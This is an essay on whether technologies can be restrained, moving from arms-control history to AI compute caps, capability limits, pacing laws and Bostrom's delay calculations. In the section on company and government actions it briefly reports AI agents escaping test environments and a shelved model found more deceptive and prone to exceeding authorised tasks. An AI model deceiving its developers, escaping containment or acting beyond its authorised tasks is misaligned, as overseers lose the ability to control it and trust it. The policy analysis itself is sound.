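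How much it helps to limit a technology's spread depends on the danger. The political scientist Joseph Nye argues in Project Syndicate's *The Non-Proliferation Problem* that a world with few nuclear states is much safer than one with many, even if nobody can reduce the number to zero. That is plausible for a weapon that harms people when an owner chooses to use it, but limiting a technology to a few owners would not help if it might cause a catastrophe the first time anyone built it.

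### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, after running a programme for more than twenty-five years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban countries from developing, producing or stockpiling a whole class of weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. During the 1970s it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories disguised as civilian facilities. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

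The usual explanation for the restraint that did occur is that the weapons had little military value. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones. This fits the American decision well, since germs take days to work, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

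The claim that biological weapons were useless to a country with nuclear weapons doesn't fit the Soviet decision. The Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons, yet its scientists prepared smallpox and plague for use in war. Governments with similar arsenals therefore judged biological weapons very differently, and an analyst who calls them useless in hindsight is siding with the American judgment. Some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their program. This resembles an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention did little to create that trust because it has no inspection system.

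The convention did not stop a determined superpower, but its failure was limited. Neither superpower is known to have used these weapons in a war with the other, and most countries never built them. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the treaty.

### Radioactive dust, rain and guns

Maas collected many more cases of strategic technologies that governments delayed or dropped, and people at the time thought many of these technologies were inevitable. The cases vary a lot in strength.

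The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material that an army would scatter to make ground uninhabitable, without a treaty. But they also had atomic bombs, which worked faster, so under the proponents' test this case is very weak evidence that a technology giving a decisive advantage can be held back.

Weather modification is an even weaker example. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds over enemy supply routes, hoping rain would turn the routes to mud. Nobody has shown that the seeding made much difference to the rain. Maas credits treaties with ending such programmes, but the United States stopped the flights in 1972, after the press had found out about them and about five years before the treaty against hostile use of the weather.

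Maas also lists Tokugawa Japan's restrictions on guns as a 250-year ban, but many historians wouldn't call them a ban, because farmers kept large numbers of guns to scare boar and deer away from their crops. The shoguns had also won the civil wars, so they were keeping an established weapon marginal while they had no rivals.

### How to count the record

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been. Museums and history books show the weapons that somebody built, but records of a weapon that was considered and rejected may be classified or may not exist. People also remember the failures of arms control better than its successes. When a government drops a project because of its risks, later writers often assume it would never have worked.

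A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose governments considered 100 powerful weapons, built 70 and declined 30. If historians know about every weapon built but only one in five of those declined, they will count 70 built and 6 declined. It will then seem that governments declined 8% of the weapons they considered, when the true figure is 30%.

The opposite error is to count it as restraint when governments reject weapons that couldn't have worked, as some did. If 20 of the 30 declined weapons would have failed anyway, governments gave up only 10 of the 80 that could have worked, or 12.5%. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and that governments sometimes stopped because of cost, infighting or a belief that the technology wouldn't work. Several of his cases, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, involved cost as well as risk.

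Neither his list nor AI Impacts' collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because that would require choosing the cases before knowing how they turned out. The secret study of 1963 comes close, because it named eight likely nuclear states in advance, and four of them eventually built the bomb. Historians could do the same with old military forecasts by listing every weapon that the planners thought feasible and decisive, then counting how many exist.

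### What would refute the thesis?

Proponents can answer any case of restraint by saying that nobody has built the technology yet or, if nobody seems likely to, that it wasn't useful enough. Either reply may be right in a particular case, and two abandoned American projects on Maas's list lend support to the first. The United States gave up a cruise missile driven by a nuclear ramjet in 1964. SIPRI reports that Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and claims to have flown one more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025. The United States also cancelled Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, in the 1990s. The Trump administration's Golden Dome missile defence, which SIPRI says may cost $1.2 trillion, would put interceptors in space.

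These are good examples of delay without prevention, although the delays lasted for decades. But if proponents use both replies together, without giving a date for the first or a measure of usefulness for the second, nothing that happens could count against their argument. Luke Drago titled his reply to Barnett and colleagues *Technocalvinism*, after the Christian doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. The comparison is unfair to anyone who will say in advance what would prove them wrong.

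A proponent could make the thesis testable by measuring the advantage before the outcome is known, perhaps by what governments are willing to spend or what their military planners say a weapon would be worth. The proponent would also have to set a deadline and say how many builders the thesis predicts. For instance, the thesis might predict that if two major powers judge a weapon feasible and decisive, at least one will have it within thirty years. Several exceptions would refute a claim about what usually happens, though a single one would not.

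Healey said in 1960 that every country able to make the bomb had made it. That claim is testable, and if it had been a law, dozens of countries would have nuclear weapons today. Barnett and colleagues say only that efforts to prevent development will fail, which the nuclear case can't refute because somebody did develop the bomb. Their claim is harder to refute than Healey's, but a particular country can learn much less from it about what it has to do.

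Believers in restraint can protect their view in the same way, by saying after every failure that the government didn't really try or wanted only to control exports. Britain's machinery laws were a serious attempt that lasted decades, and they failed to keep the machines in the country. Anyone who thinks better enforcement would have worked should say what it would have involved and cost.

### What made restraint easier

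The cases don't reliably show how often restraint succeeds, so it is more useful to ask what the successes had in common. Maas names three features that helped countries hold back on their own: a long and uncertain path to the finished technology with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged all three absent or weaker in AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds that coordination is harder for AI on most counts. Robichaud adds that it matters whether the technology needs a scarce ingredient and whether people have already seen it cause harm.

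| Feature | Where it helped | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to sell before the end | Nuclear-powered aircraft | No, companies sell each new model |
| One institution in charge | Military research projects | No, companies in several countries compete |
| Public aversion | Nuclear and biological weapons | Partly, since many people are worried but many also use it |
| Low military value | Biological weapons, for the United States | No |
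| A scarce ingredient that inspectors can find | Nuclear weapons | Partly, because the largest models need huge computing centres |
| Military use separable from civilian use | Nuclear weapons, in part | Mostly not |
| Stigma for the builder | Nuclear and biological weapons | No, leading the field brings prestige |
| Terrible harm already visible | Nuclear weapons, after Hiroshima | Not on that scale |

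AI does badly on this list, but the rows don't all matter equally. Nuclear weapons had enormous military value and their spread still slowed, so restraint can work even on a useful technology. But making them takes highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce and require large, expensive plants. Robichaud thinks computing power is the most likely equivalent for AI, since people can locate the biggest clusters of machines. However, it is harder for an inspector to tell what a computing centre is doing than what enriched uranium could be for, and experts don't agree on which uses of computing are dangerous.

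Robichaud also advises people not to despair if the first rules are weak, because nuclear controls took about three decades to become strong. This history is only partly encouraging for anyone who wants to limit how many actors have a technology, because by the time India's test prompted governments to tighten the controls, seven countries already had the bomb or the means to make it.

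## What could slow artificial intelligence now?

Most practical plans for slowing AI rest on Robichaud's comparison between computing power and enriched uranium. Developers train a large model on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A single Nvidia chip of the time, performing about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would have needed more than a thousand years. Finishing in ninety days would have required about 4,300 chips at full speed, and in practice perhaps three times as many, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

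*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are well suited to regulation because inspectors can detect and count them, governments can withhold them, and few companies make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. A government could therefore license large purchases, keep a register of big data centres and require their owners to report long training runs.

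Controlling AI through chips is much harder once training is over. Aguirre cites leaked figures suggesting that about 128 chips were enough to run GPT-4 at a satisfactory speed. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it for almost nothing. So governments that want to use chips to control AI have to act before a model is finished.

### Limits on computation

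Aguirre wants an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one neural network, and another on how fast the network can run. Governments would set the limits nationally and internationally and check compliance through security features in the hardware. He thinks systems below the limits could provide nearly all the benefits people want. In early 2024 he placed the limits somewhat beyond the best models of the day, and asked developers not to train networks that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Developers have since come much closer to training such networks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which has been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for over 160 years. Imposing the limits Aguirre proposed would now mean taking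 away models that people already use, which is harder than not building them.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped found, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The statement has no threshold or means of enforcement, so a government that adopted the ban would still need a way to know when somebody was breaking it.

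The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, filled in those details a month later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to go into a monitored facility.

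MIRI's draft treaty would limit training runs to a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4, but that limit alone would not be enough for long. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years, so developers could soon match GPT-4 without breaking the limit. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. This ban would be the hardest provision to enforce, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what a few researchers are working on. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

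### Limits on ability

OpenAI has proposed limiting the result of training instead. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to guess the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of writing, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives each token that actually comes next a probability pᵢ, then over N tokens:

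loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, which means the models' average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among that many equally likely tokens.

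Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not exceed it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning, a practice he expects to become less reliable.

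Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

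Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss doesn't loosen when training becomes more efficient. But measuring loss requires someone inside the company, whereas an inspector can count chips from outside.

The companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 3 on the same sentence. If one divides it into four tokens and the other into six, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. The companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would need a text that is in nobody's training data.

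A bigger problem is that pretraining is only the first stage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports that in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. He warns that capping pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

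OpenAI's own history supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025, including its first models that reason at length. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data.)

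Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would achieve. He found that among models with published weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as ability at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, particularly if a cap drove companies to put everything into the later stages. His result suggests that Pachocki's limit would slow progress but not stop it, and that companies would need to combine it with direct tests of ability. Pachocki allows for such tests by basing the limits on perplexity "and other measurements".

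### A waiting period

Dario Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing AI. In January 2026 he thought that even a substantial slowdown was untenable. By September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, general pacing of the frontier, and a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI.

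The speed limit is a compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it to improve the next one. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The effect depends on how long the development cycle already is. If a company takes 180 days to produce each new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait by half. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by almost half, and a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. A fixed wait would therefore slow development more in the runaway case that Amodei is worried about than it does now. It wouldn't stop a company from making a bigger improvement with each model.

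### What companies and governments have done

Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so users waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship model.

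Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Competitive pressure should have made the delay expensive, but Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the news. This gives no sign that investors punish a company for a short delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and they may have been reacting to something else.

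Governments have mostly acted on models that are finished or nearly so. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that got out of their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, Europe can keep a dangerous model off its market but can't stop a company from building it and using it internally.

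The American state laws require much less. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York will also require frameworks from January 2027, along with incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

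At the federal level, President Trump persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms: the companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. They promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only a start.

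On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They were mainly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Local opposition and changing rules once made American reactors slow and expensive to build, and could do the same to data centres. But this may slow AI less than it slowed nuclear power, because electricity has to be generated fairly near the towns that use it, while a company can train a model in another state or country and send the results anywhere.

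| Restraint | Who can enforce it | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Development |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Development |
| White House accord | Nobody | Auditing, by promise |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Release in Europe, and disclosure |
| California and New York laws | State officials | Disclosure |
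| Illinois law | State officials | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 |
| Votes on data centres | Local governments | Development, through construction |

The local votes only make construction harder. Every other restraint on development is one that a company imposed on itself and can lift when it likes.

### Why ordinary projects stop

Organisations sometimes abandon AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reports 91 abandoned systems in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. About 85% of them were already in use. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the decisions, public or expert criticism to about half, and legal trouble to about 40%.

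A database of scandals leaves out projects that ended without one, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners. The 28 who qualified described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that they thought their organisation should have abandoned. Many of the abandoned projects had ended before launch. Of the 17 cases, 14 involved development problems such as poor data or weak performance, and 9 involved a shortage of money, time or expertise. Only 3 involved ethical concerns, and only 1 involved legal ones.

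The sample is tiny and volunteers chose which cases to report, but the contrast between the two sources is believable. Outsiders see the projects that caused harm, while most failed projects stop quietly because they don't work or cost too much. Even when a system is accused of doing harm, its makers may give cost as the reason for stopping it. Stanford researchers withdrew a language model called Alpaca after criticism that it spread misinformation, but the only factor from Chappidi and Singh's study that a university spokesperson's statement mentioned was the cost of running it.

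These ordinary constraints are weak at the frontier, where the models perform well and investors supply the money. Stopping one project also often just moves the work elsewhere. One organisation in the survey gave up on its own language model partly because buying one was cheaper, which gave the large developers another customer. Chappidi and Singh also excluded many cases from their count because the system had come back. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh. Cost stops more projects than ethical concerns do, so anyone who wants to slow AI might achieve more through liability for harm or expensive compulsory testing than through another code of ethics.

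### Money, copies and rivals

Large spending commitments work against a slowdown. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count relayed in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The sum includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. These companies will lobby hard against any rule that leaves their data centres idle. A cap on frontier AI need not have that effect, since data centres also run existing models for paying customers, but a treaty as strict as MIRI's would. The spending also makes the industry vulnerable. It has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, and if revenue disappoints, lenders could slow AI more abruptly than any regulator has.

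Published weights are a more lasting obstacle to slowing AI. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report which found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The report warned that removing them later would take years. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so governments can't take back what these models can already do. But training a much more powerful model still takes a very large number of chips, so the spread of existing models doesn't determine whether anyone will train one.

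The few months also matter to any country thinking of stopping alone. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Their disagreement depends largely on how long it takes to learn to control such systems. America might manage it within its own lead if a year is enough, but would need an agreement with China if it takes ten.

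Such an agreement is easier if both governments fear the technology more than restraint, as in an assurance game. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

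The essay counts against the common assumption that Chinese leaders see AI only as a prize. But it isn't a policy, and a government that was behind would have reason to talk up the danger if that might slow the leader. An offer to let inspectors into data centres would be better evidence that China's leaders take the danger seriously. In October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He did so even though the heads of the leading American companies and a leading Chinese party journal now describe a similar danger.

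### Delay, a cap and prevention

A single company can decide to delay a model despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so in 2026, and the delays lasted weeks. But such delays do little to slow the whole field unless rivals slow down as well.

A cap on frontier AI would hold back every leading developer at once, but nobody has yet achieved one. It could be physically enforced, because the chips come from few suppliers and the largest data centres are easy to find. It would still need a measure that companies can't get round, inspectors with access to their work, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing. All three are technically possible, although the agreement looks unlikely while Trump refuses to discuss it. The cap would also need frequent tightening as training became more efficient.

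Permanent prevention is far harder for the same reason. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 33,000-fold in ten years. One of the Nvidia chips in Aguirre's example could then train a model like GPT-4 in about twelve days. The trend may well slow down, but small groups could still later develop an ability that a cap forbids today. Governments would then have to control research or ordinary computers, probably for as long as anyone knew how to build AI.

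Few of the proposals aim to prevent the technology for ever. Aguirre comes closest, suggesting that people should perhaps never build superhuman AI. The signatories of the 2025 statement would lift their proposed ban once scientists and the public were satisfied, MIRI wants to prevent only "premature" superintelligence, and Altman and Brockman expect their limits to loosen as safeguards improve. Proving that nobody can prevent the technology for ever would not refute the last three proposals.

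## If a technology can only be delayed, is delay worth having?

The claim that a technology will arrive eventually is compatible with waits of very different lengths. Suppose that N actors could build it, and that each has the same chance p of succeeding in any year, independently of the others. Then:

chance that somebody succeeds in a given year = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

average wait in years = 1 / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

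For ten actors, this gives:

| Each actor's chance per year | Average wait | Built within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 years | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 20 years | 39% | 92% | 99.3% |

If each actor's chance is 0.5%, a child born today will probably have started school before the technology arrives, and may well be an adult. Anyone who looks only at the last column will miss this delay and call the technology inevitable either way.

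The formula's result depends heavily on the actors being independent. If all ten lacked the same component and would all get it in the same year, they would be no faster than one actor, and the average wait at a 5% annual chance would be 20 years instead of 2.5. Shared obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, therefore delay a technology far more than obstacles to one actor, since stopping one of ten independent actors would add only about eleven weeks. The formula also assumes that the annual chance stays constant, but it usually rises as tools improve, so the longer waits in the table are probably too long.

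Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any delay that can't last for ever as "essentially zero time", and any rule that wouldn't stop every dangerous project as worthless. She says this suspicion may well be unfair, but it fits Barnett and colleagues fairly well, since they write that barriers "only delay the inevitable" without estimating how long the delay might be.

### What a year of delay costs

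Delay can do enormous harm. Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case against it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. He argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health, so many who die during a delay could otherwise have lived much longer. It might also help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, so a world without it isn't safe either. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as people often do, because a patient who postpones surgery still has a disease that may kill them.

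A simple sum shows how much safety a delay has to buy. Suppose the technology would save 30 million lives a year, about half of those now lost, and that 8.2 billion people are alive. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives, while each percentage point of extra risk that everyone dies costs 82 million on average. The two costs are equal when:

reduction in risk = 30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37%

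A year's delay saves lives among people now alive if it cuts the risk of everyone's death by more than about 0.37 percentage points. If the technology would prevent all 62 million deaths that year, the threshold rises to about 0.76 points. A year of safety work that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would exceed both thresholds, but one that lowered it from 1% to 0.9% would meet neither.

This sum counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If everyone could expect only an ordinary lifespan, counting years of life instead of deaths would favour delay. But if the technology gave people centuries of health, an eighty-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose about as much as a child.

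### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts years of life. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch everyone's death rate would stay at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 33%.

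Most people who want a delay don't want it to last for ever, so his results on timing are more useful. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% each year). His formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table gives some of the waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds best. The last column applies a 3% discount rate, meaning that people value each later year of life about 3% less than the year before.

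| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work is fast, and can be pointless if that work is very slow. But the results are less stable than Bostrom suggests. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, modest discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

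The death rate Bostrom assumes has an even larger effect. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 0.76% of the population a year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the lower death rate in his formula lengthens the justified wait from eight months to about eleven years, and reduces the risk at the end of the wait from 19% to about 6%. The true wait is slightly shorter because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the case for haste is still much weaker than his table implies.

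Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises hurrying until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This would be sensible if somebody could reliably arrange the pause. But developers would have to hold back just when the technology was most valuable, and Bostrom estimates that the leader would be a small number of months ahead.

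Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to a thousand, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The risk most people would accept is probably closer to his guess than to a threshold of 97%. But the demand for consent applies to delay too, and a dying patient who would gladly take the risk hasn't consented to it.

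### Counting future people

Bostrom's 2026 calculation deliberately leaves out people who don't yet exist. Counting them, as he did in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), makes delay much easier to justify, because extinction would prevent every later generation from living, while a delay only makes them start later. Suppose humanity could have T more years, all about equally good. A year's delay then loses 1/T of the future, so it is worth having if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1/T. If T is a million years, the threshold is 0.0001 percentage points, several thousand times lower than 0.37. If T is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, roughly the figure Bostrom gave in 2003.

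The figure of ten million years shouldn't be taken literally, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose war and engineered diseases together have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and that the technology would remove this danger. To be worthwhile, a year's delay then has to cut the technology's own risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the other dangers come to 1% a year, the delay has to cut that risk by about one point. For anyone who counts future people, deaths from ageing therefore hardly affect the answer. It depends on whether a year of safety work reduces the technology's risk by more than the yearly risk from the other dangers it would remove.

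Many philosophers deny that failing to create people harms anyone. They can still give some weight to the future, because people now alive care about what happens after them. Bostrom thinks concern for grandchildren, who have time to wait, roughly cancels concern for parents, who don't. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out the concern he also has for generations not yet born.

### The precautionary principle

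All these calculations depend on an estimate of the risk, and nobody has a reliable one for a new technology. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

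The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak signs of harm lead to research, stronger signs to public warnings, and still stronger ones to controls. He rejects a strong form under which governments must regulate anything that might plausibly endanger people or nature, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so the rule forbids them all. Germany's closure of its reactors, for example, removed the risk of a nuclear accident but increased deaths from air pollution.

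Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, wrongly assume that nature is safe, and worry most about whatever comes easily to mind. Governments are also selective about which risks they guard against. When he wrote, Europe had been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

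Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal. This reply is convincing for a pesticide that has a safer substitute, but less so for a transformative technology, because its supporters and opponents can both point to millions of possible deaths.

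In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle. It uses the maximin rule, under which people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious, because it would have people give up a huge gain to avoid a slightly worse loss. Gardiner therefore limits it to decisions that meet four conditions:

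- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. The buyer gives up a little money, which matters relatively little, to rule out ruin.

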